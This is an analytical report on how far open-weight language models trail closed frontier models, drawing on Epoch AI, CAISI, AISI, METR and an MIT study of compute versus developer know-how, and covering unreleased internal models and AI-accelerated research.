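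The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat overestimated. People who run these tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese open-weight models so that the developer never sees the questions, but those companies sometimes run the models badly, which can lower their scores. Some of the tests were also less private for closed labs than for others. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath, one of the mathematics tests, which could have raised its scores and made the lag look longer.

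Bad hosting can't explain CAISI's results, though. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on cloud servers it controlled, and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. It also found that the setup can matter, because GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a particular prompt from Z.ai.

Epoch AI accepts that its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests and partly because closed labs don't always release their best models. Private tests are a better guide than public benchmarks to how a model will handle unfamiliar work, and they suggest a lag of six months or more for the first half of 2026.

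### Different skills and different indices

Governments pay particular attention to hacking, and the evidence on the lag there is fairly good. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, a range that comes from two kinds of test.

The first has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A model gets five attempts at each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

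For the second, AISI built simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without help. The attack on one of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled, and on average got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

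CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on different hacking tasks and also found it similar to Opus 4.6, so two governments independently estimated the lag at about four months. The AISI team did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real lag could be slightly shorter.

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that GLM-5.2's performance did not show whether open developers would soon match them. In October, Epoch AI put the lag on its own cyber index at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures can't be used to tell whether the lag grew, though a longer lag would be expected after a jump that open developers had not yet matched.

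The lag differs for other skills. When Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months. That was a long lag, because the top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months during that period. The lag also depends on model size. Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home, but Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

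An index combines skills with unequal lags, so the choice of tests can change the measured lag a great deal. On the index that Raschka used, DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, was 130 days behind, measured from the release of o1-preview. In Epoch AI's table, R1 scores almost four points higher than o1-preview, and the first closed model above it is the full version of o1, released on 17 December 2024, 34 days before R1. On a composite that Cloutier and colleagues built for SemiAnalysis, R1 was 12.1 points behind the closed frontier at the start of what they call the reasoning era, and DeepSeek did not close that gap until it released an improved R1 in May 2025.

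Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o on Raschka's index, which put it 71 days behind. On the ECI, it scores 0.14 points higher than GPT-4o did at launch, so the first closed model above it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag falls to 33 days.

With this in mind, the main recent estimates are easier to compare:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average for January–May 2026, near-ties count as caught up | 4 months |
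| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, but the open model must score higher | 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on non-public tests | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, partly on non-public tests | 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on release day | 64 days |
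| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo on 3 December | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's two-month lag is the shortest in the table, but it comes from one strong model on one index. The difference between it and CAISI's eight months does not show that open developers gained half a year between May and November. CAISI might well estimate a lag longer than two months for K3.1 Pro, just as it estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro than DeepSeek did.

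### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim about the trend, that the time open developers take to catch up with closed models halves with each new era of language models. They identify three eras: early scaling, when labs mostly made models bigger; reasoning, when models learned to work through a problem before answering; and the current era of agents. For each era they chose four benchmarks that people cared about at the time. They scored models on each benchmark relative to the best result, which they set to 100, and averaged the scores. They then measured how long open developers took to catch up with the closed model that began the era.

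The first era began with a wide gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. Open developers did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. Catching up took 8.5 months in the second era and 4.8 months in the third, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5.

Three eras are very few points for a law of halving, and the third point depends on which closed model opened the era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5, which many people regard as the first reliable agent. But GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests, and open developers needed six months to pass it. Going from 8.5 months to six is an improvement of about 30%, well short of halving. (The authors reported both figures, to their credit.)

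Closed labs have also been releasing models much more often. Cloutier and colleagues give the average time between leading closed releases in each era as 213, 120 and 51 days. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives a different picture:

| Era | Closed model | Open model that passed it | Catch-up time | Catch-up time in closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 2.4 |
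| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 8.5 months | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 2.9 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 3.6 |

Open developers are no closer to closed labs than they were in 2023 if the lag is counted in releases. Months are usually more useful, because companies and governments have to plan in calendar time. But part of the apparent halving of the lag in months may come from closed labs releasing smaller improvements more often, which makes the first model of an era easier to match. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, the best closed model was already six ECI points ahead.

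Epoch AI measured the whole frontier instead of one starting model per era, and found no such decline. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of three months and a score gap of about seven points. In May 2026 it estimated four months and eight points. This is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the earlier average covers almost three years, from January 2023 to October 2025, while the later one covers five months. Seven points is also just inside the later estimate's confidence interval.

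In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown modestly since, on both public and private tests. But AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk, from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for the two models it tested in 2026.

Open models were probably further behind in the past. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Those figures come from individual tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the three-month lag measured by the ECI. Still, nobody in 2026 reports an overall lag close to 22 months. Open developers probably caught up a good deal between 2023 and early 2025, and since then the lag seems to have risen and fallen with individual releases, without a clear trend.

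That makes extrapolation risky. One extrapolation from June 2026 put the lag at zero on 3 December 2026, the same day that Raschka published his figure of 93 days.

The choice of scale can produce this kind of error. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* recalculated a Twitter chart using the ECI instead of the Artificial Analysis index. The lag seemed to collapse at the end of the Twitter chart but not in the recalculated version. The author suspected that the original made no logistic assumption about scores. A plain average of percentages would then squeeze the best models together as they approach 100%, so a follower would seem to catch up suddenly. A logistic scale, like the σ in CAISI's formula, spreads them out again, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures.

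### When an open model comes first

A composite score can also rank an open model above a closed one that the score's own creators prefer to use. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite for the agent era, though they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. Taken literally, a higher score would mean that open developers had passed the best closed model about a month after its release.

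They give two reasons. The first is that Anthropic has built better products around its model, including Claude Code, which has little to do with what the model itself can do. The second is that benchmarks, especially public ones, are an imperfect substitute for real work, since a developer can create training tasks that closely imitate them. Training on a closed model's answers could have a similar effect. Their preference is only one firm's experience, and habit may play a part in it, but it is still informative because they had every reason to trust a composite they had designed themselves.

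Other measures put Kimi K3 behind. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind at release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) goes through the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot itself published results. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Fable 5 on only 12, even though Moonshot chose which results to publish. The SemiAnalysis composite averages just four tests, so a strong result on one or two can be enough to put a model ahead. One of the four is DeepSWE, the coding benchmark on which Kimi K3.1 Pro later beat Claude Fable 5.2.

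## Unreleased models and unpublished knowledge

The lag figures in the last section are measured from the day a closed lab releases a model to customers. The lab's staff have usually had the model for weeks or months by then, and some models are never released. Labs also know things about training that outsiders can't work out by using the product. So the labs are further ahead than public scores suggest, but it's hard to say by how much.

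### Finished models waiting for release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before it released the model in March 2023. It therefore already had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model in November 2022. Anyone comparing public models that winter would have left out GPT-4.

Cloutier and colleagues bring up this delay to answer an objection to their finding that open developers are catching up faster. Closed labs may now spend more time on safety testing than Moonshot or Z.ai do. Their models would then be older when released, and open developers would seem to catch up sooner than they really do. They reply that long delays are not new. Even if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, they write, only 114 days passed before it released Fable.

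That is a fair reply about the trend, although it compares only two models and assumes the mid-February date. It is less reassuring about the size of the lead, because 114 days is nearly as long as the four-month public lag Epoch AI measured for early 2026.

Labs also keep improving models while outsiders wait. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. In February, Anthropic probably didn't have a model as good as its June releases, so 114 days may overstate how long it alone had that level of ability.

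A wait like this lengthens the lag between a lab having a model and anyone being able to download a better one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which beat it, 147 days later. If Anthropic had finished training its model 114 days before release, the figure for Mythos, the lag would be 261 days, or more than eight and a half months instead of under five.

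But Moonshot must also have finished Kimi K2.6 some time before releasing it. To compare when the two companies finished training, we have to subtract that wait:

time between the two training dates = public lag + closed lab's wait − open developer's wait

If Moonshot waited 40 days to release its model, the model was 221 days behind. If it also waited 114 days, the two waits cancel out and the gap is 147 days again. Open developers sometimes do wait. For example, Moonshot waited 12 days to release Kimi K3.1 Pro.

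The simple sum, 261 days, is the right number for a government that wants to know how long after a lab has a hacking ability everyone else can download a model with that ability. But it overstates how far Moonshot's researchers are behind Anthropic's.

### Models that outsiders never get to use

A model that nobody outside the lab can test is usually missing from public indexes. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score. The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 also came from an unreleased model. Outsiders could read the proofs but couldn't run the model on a benchmark to compare it with Kimi.

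Anthropic's unreleased models are easier to compare with public ones, because METR published scores for some of them in November 2026. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the four models on METR's list. One dates from 2022. The others are called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, which are both public.

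Model 4 was therefore 4.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5. Closed labs gained 12 to 20 points a year between 2024 and 2026, so this lead equals two and a half to four months of progress if a point means about the same on both indices. The lead would be shorter at Anthropic's current pace, which seems to be faster.

Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, but it already has a better model that it hasn't released. In early December its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss since the first Claude in 2023. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the record includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scores well above Fable 5.2 on general ability. OpenAI had published a similar record two weeks earlier, which also included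 an unreleased model from November.

A company that trains a new model every month or two will nearly always have one that its customers haven't seen, so having unreleased models doesn't mean that a lab is hoarding them. Each model may stay private only briefly, but the lab's staff keep their head start as long as another is on the way.

### What insiders know

A lab can also release a model while keeping the method behind it secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the large improvement in Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains the company could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Anthropic interviewed the people involved to confirm this, but would not describe the advance because the details were "research-sensitive". If that account is right, at least one unpublished discovery was worth months of ordinary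 progress.

An older example is OpenAI's work on reasoning, which existed under the name Q* by November 2023, ten months before customers got the first reasoning model, o1-preview.

The safety researcher in the discussion of the four positions considered several kinds of knowledge when he estimated that a lab's private information was worth about two and a half months of waiting. He thought the most important kind was how labs train models to behave well. The public knows very little, for example, about how labs do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with training for ability.

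He gave less weight to early knowledge of what new models can do. Competition now pushes labs to release models soon after training and testing them, so he doubted that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. Labs' models also surprise their own employees. The people who built ChatGPT, for example, didn't expect the public's reaction to it.

He gave the least weight to algorithms and architectures. He argued that the labs probably don't have many big technical secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. But he conceded that open developers had probably relied heavily on distillation, which weakens the argument a lot because the score gap then understates how far behind their methods are.

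His estimate also counts only what helps make AI go well, and he thought that no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1 had been important for understanding how to align models. By that standard, a secret method that cut training costs by two-thirds might count for almost nothing, even though it would be very valuable to a competitor.

One person who replied to him argued that reading a lab's private documents is worth much less than working there, because employees can run their own experiments and learn from the results. Another thought the similar scores were misleading because open developers concentrate on coding and agents and are further behind on other things. This person added that open developers have less reason to keep benchmark questions out of their training data, but agreed that the labs had few technical secrets and attributed most of their lead to compute. Commenters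 also disagreed somewhat about character training, which one considered fairly open already.

If overconfident employees ignore outside research, as the earlier objection suggests they may, they could be ahead on their lab's favourite approach but behind an ordinary reader of public papers on another. The lab's knowledge would then have gaps, rather than being everything in public plus some extra months of progress. The person who raised the objection gave no example from an AI lab. The weakness is plausible, but nobody has shown how common it is.

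### Whether AI research assistants are lengthening the lead

The same safety researcher expected insiders' advantage to shrink for a while and then grow. Once a lab's own models sped up its research enough to put it safely ahead, it would feel less pressure to release them. Others have suggested that such a lab might hide its progress altogether, to keep rivals from racing harder or governments from stepping in. But it would still need money from investors, who like to see that a lab has customers.

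The best evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

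The main public evidence is the AECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

Unreleased models matter for this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic figure was about 1.7. He writes that the recent internal models make it hard to believe that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, though one could argue this from the public models alone.

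Doubling the overall pace requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, and Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.
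2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done. So researchers must do 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, so the multiple has to keep growing. Cotra's guess for today is about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's figure, but her calculation depends heavily on the assumption in the second step, and people are often bad at judging their own productivity.

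Faster research at Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lengthen the lag, because open developers can use AI for research too. Suppose closed and open developers each gain 16 points a year, and open developers are 8 points behind, a lag of six months. If the closed lab doubles its pace for a year and open developers don't, the gap grows to 24 points and the lag to nine months. If both double their pace, the gap stays at 8 points and the lag falls to three months.

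Anthropic may have sped up more than the rest of the industry. METR found an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.4 figure includes models from OpenAI and Google, so it is not an estimate for open developers.

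The public lag shows no clear sign of growing either. But when progress is faster, each delay hides more of it. At 16 points a year, a lab that waits 114 days to release a model has time to gain another 5 points, and at twice that pace it has time to gain 10. Meanwhile, its researchers can work with models that open developers can neither use nor distil. The internal lead has therefore probably grown in points, but its length in months remains uncertain.

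### What Anthropic redacted

METR had to let Anthropic remove any non-public information before publication. METR could still state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration are also missing.

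These figures would help most in measuring a lead in knowledge. Outsiders could compare an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's methods improve with the methods that open developers publish, and the bottlenecks would give some idea of whether the faster pace can last. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found a few tricks that others will soon rediscover or has a growing collection that they lack. Even the redacted material might not settle the question, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

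METR also couldn't check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, because Anthropic dropped that part of the plan midway. The assessment covers only one company.

A lab's earlier public statements are not a safe substitute for its unpublished knowledge. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the document's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

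Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is some evidence about the lead. It said they were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, so it evidently believes that at least some competitors don't have this information yet. It might be wrong, and companies have reasons to be secretive even when their secrets aren't worth much. But Anthropic had let METR's staff see the material for eleven weeks and still considered it too useful to competitors to publish.

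## Whether compute or know-how accounts for the lead

If Raschka is right that money and hardware, not ideas, separate the developers, Anthropic's secrecy protects its lead much less. The best statistical evidence favors the hardware explanation, but it covers very few models from the leading closed labs and no reasoning models.

### The MIT study

Mertens and colleagues, the source of the 80–90% figure mentioned earlier, collected 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens (the pieces of text a model reads in training), a standard estimate of the number of calculations. Then they fitted this equation:

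ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δₜ + νⱼ + ε

Here *y* is the score, and the left side is its log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50%. The constant β₀ sets the starting level. The other terms divide the credit:

- **β·log₁₀(c)** is scaling, the effect of the training compute *c*.
- **δₜ** is shared progress, meaning whatever made models from period *t* better for the same compute, regardless of who built them. There are three periods of nine to twelve months.
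- **νⱼ** is the "secret sauce" of developer *j*, its average advantage at equal compute.
- **ε** is whatever remains, which is specific to one model.

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute, and about 83% with another tenfold increase.

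We can also express the other terms as effective compute, using the multiplier *M* on training compute that would have had the same effect as a given improvement in methods. Setting β·log₁₀(c) + δ equal to β·log₁₀(M·c) gives M = 10^(δ/β). For the last period δ is 0.692, so M is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in late 2024 to get the same score.

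The same conversion, applied to the published coefficients, gives each developer's efficiency compared with that of small developers:

| Developer | Compute factor | Statistically distinguishable from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | Yes |
| 01-AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
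| Meta | 5 | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |

Efficiency also varies between models from the same company. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. This suggests that a lab's know-how does not work equally well every time. However, some of the spread probably comes from specialised models and failed experiments, and some could come from secret methods that a company discovered partway through the period. The equation gives each developer a single fixed advantage, so it would attribute the gain from a new discovery to the individual models that used it instead of to the developer.

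Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The 80–90% figure applies to the best models. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, and this scaling contributed 2.9, more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and company know-how added 0.3, while model-specific effects subtracted 1.3.

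Know-how matters much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to that drop.

### From progress over time to a lead on one date

All this explains why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, but the lead people argue about is the gap between closed and open models on the same date. The study doesn't compare those directly, though its data allow a rough comparison.

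DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from the same period as GPT-4.5, scored 73.2%. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 63 times as much compute. The equation predicts that this much more compute would raise DeepSeek V3's score to about 92%, but GPT-4.5 scored 85%. The extra compute is therefore more than enough to explain GPT-4.5's higher score, and GPT-4.5 used its compute only about an eighth as efficiently as DeepSeek V3.

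But the developer effects imply that OpenAI is about 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek on average. The two results can both be true, because an efficient company can train an inefficient model. Still, the difference between them means the study provides little evidence about whether OpenAI or DeepSeek has the better methods.

### How far to trust the numbers

The biggest problem is that the data include few closed models. Mertens and colleagues included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because they are famous, though each had three or fewer models in the data and the other major developers needed more than three. The estimates for these companies are therefore imprecise. A rough 95% interval for OpenAI's factor runs from about 0.2 to 550, so OpenAI could be five times less efficient than a small developer or hundreds of times more efficient. The study is good evidence that some companies have an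 efficiency advantage of their own, but not that the leading closed labs lack a large one.

Closed labs also rarely publish the size of their models or training data, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models. If the estimator assumed that a good model must be big, compute would seem to explain performance even where it didn't. The researchers reran the analysis without these models, which left DeepSeek V3 as the top scorer. Scaling was still the largest contributor to progress at the frontier, but its contribution to the log-odds fell from 2.9 to 1.5.

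Another difficulty is that "company know-how" includes the benefit of teacher models. Microsoft's factor of 60.5 may partly reflect this. Its small Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic text written by other models, and Phi's total doesn't include the compute used to train those other models. A company can therefore look very efficient because someone else has already done much of the work.

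The estimate of shared progress also combines several causes. The period effect includes ideas that spread through published papers, through leaks, and through engineers changing jobs, with no way to separate them. It also includes gains from better public data and from training aimed at the benchmark. Because most of the sample comes from a leaderboard of open-weight models, the period effect mainly measures progress among open developers.

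The 7.5 estimate is also uncertain. The whole gain came between the first and second periods. Among major developers alone, Mertens and colleagues found a gain of about 2.2 times, which was statistically indistinguishable from no gain. On a harder mathematics benchmark, however, shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute, and the spread between models of one developer grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Compute still accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance on that benchmark, so the main result doesn't depend entirely on MMLU-Pro.

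### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

Since then reasoning has become much more important. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress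 in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

That is evidence for know-how, since somebody had to work out how to train these models. But reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, as does generating more reasoning before each answer. There isn't enough public data on either to repeat the MIT calculation.

The dates at which labs sped up are another clue. According to nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that its pseudonymous author still adds to, OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The author suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later, whereas METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI research assistants. If the author's explanation is right, two rich labs got the same boost about a year apart, even though OpenAI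 had shown publicly in September 2024 that reasoning models worked. That would suggest that knowing a method works isn't enough to do it well, although Anthropic may also have been short of chips.

OpenAI's pretraining started to improve again in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that its loss has fallen about seven times faster since February than it did between 2022 and 2025. One commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used compute it couldn't use before. If so, the improvement required both compute and know-how, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

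### Why a shared method leaves a tenfold gap at tenfold

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at the question from the perspective of developers with less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, or 4 × 10²⁵. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States as a whole has nine times as much compute as China.

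Epoch's central argument is that a new method helps a smaller developer catch up only if it helps that developer more than its larger rival. If a lab has 100 units of compute and an open developer has 10, and both adopt a method that triples efficiency, they have 300 and 30 units of effective compute, and the gap is still tenfold.

We can turn this gap into a lag. The open developer reaches the lab's present level when its own effective compute has grown tenfold, so

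lag in years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a tenfold gain each year as its best guess for efficiency. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 40-fold, and a tenfold gap in compute equals a lag of about seven and a half months. Epoch's range for efficiency gains is wide, from 2 to 50 times a year, which would put the lag anywhere from 13 months down to five. Most estimates of the lag in the first half of 2026 were between four and eight months, so a tenfold difference in compute could produce all of it even if both sides had equally good methods.

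This doesn't make secrecy irrelevant, because it matters who has a method before anyone publishes it. Continue with the 40-fold growth rate and a method that triples efficiency:

| Who uses the method | Gap in effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Only the closed lab | 30-fold | 11 months |
| Both | 10-fold | 7.5 months |
| Only the open developer | 3.3-fold | 4 months |

An open developer who publishes such a method gives up three and a half months of catching up, if the lab didn't already have the method and can adopt it immediately. If the lab's method leaks, the open developer gains the same amount. The symmetry argument is right that a method everyone already has doesn't affect the gap, but the gap can change when one side shares a method the other lacked.

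Some shared methods even widen the gap, because they work better at larger scale. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a tenfold difference in compute between two developers would have become about a 26-fold difference in effective compute after both switched.

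Most methods are probably less extreme. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers in which mixture-of-experts models give a gain of 1.1 times at 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times at 10²⁵. If the gain rises steadily, a tenfold gap in compute would grow only to about thirteenfold. The MIT study also tested whether the benefit of compute changed over time. It found increases, but they were too uncertain to count as evidence.

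Epoch considers three ways for a developer with less compute to catch up:

1. **Inventing better methods.** Epoch doubts that this favours the smaller developer. A shortage of chips does encourage thrift, and a risky experiment costs less when the training run is small. But testing ideas takes compute, and the big labs can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.
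2. **Copying the leaders' methods.** This helps, but the leaders can copy too, especially from open models.
3. **Training on the leaders' outputs.** This is the only route that Epoch thinks clearly favours the smaller developer. It guesses that the savings are several-fold, which is probably not enough to cover a tenfold gap.

Epoch concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, but admits that its evidence is limited. There is some disagreement about how well developers with fewer chips can compensate. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit efficiency for the companies' progress.

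Compute and know-how are hard to separate because labs use compute to run the experiments that improve their methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses another researcher's model, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, a lab with the same staff and ten times the compute for experiments would improve its methods 2.8 times as fast. Epoch reports that labs use most of their compute for experiments, but the MIT equation counts only the compute that went into the finished model. Much of what the equation attributes to a company's proprietary know-how may therefore come from the compute it used for experiments.

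### What counts as efficiency

Estimates of how quickly methods improve vary widely. The MIT figure of 7.5 works out at about 3.5 times a year, and Epoch's best guess is 10. An online analysis, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a much higher rate, while Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. The estimates differ partly because people use "efficiency" to mean very different things.

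Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts them into five groups:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, better optimizers | Under 10 times since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its basic settings |
| Handling long texts | Cheaper forms of attention | Important, but he can't put a number on it |
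| Tuning to the hardware | Faster chip code, lower-precision numbers | Perhaps 20 times over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation, filtering | Large, but he isn't sure how large |
| New abilities | Reasoning, images, use of tools | Not really a matter of efficiency |

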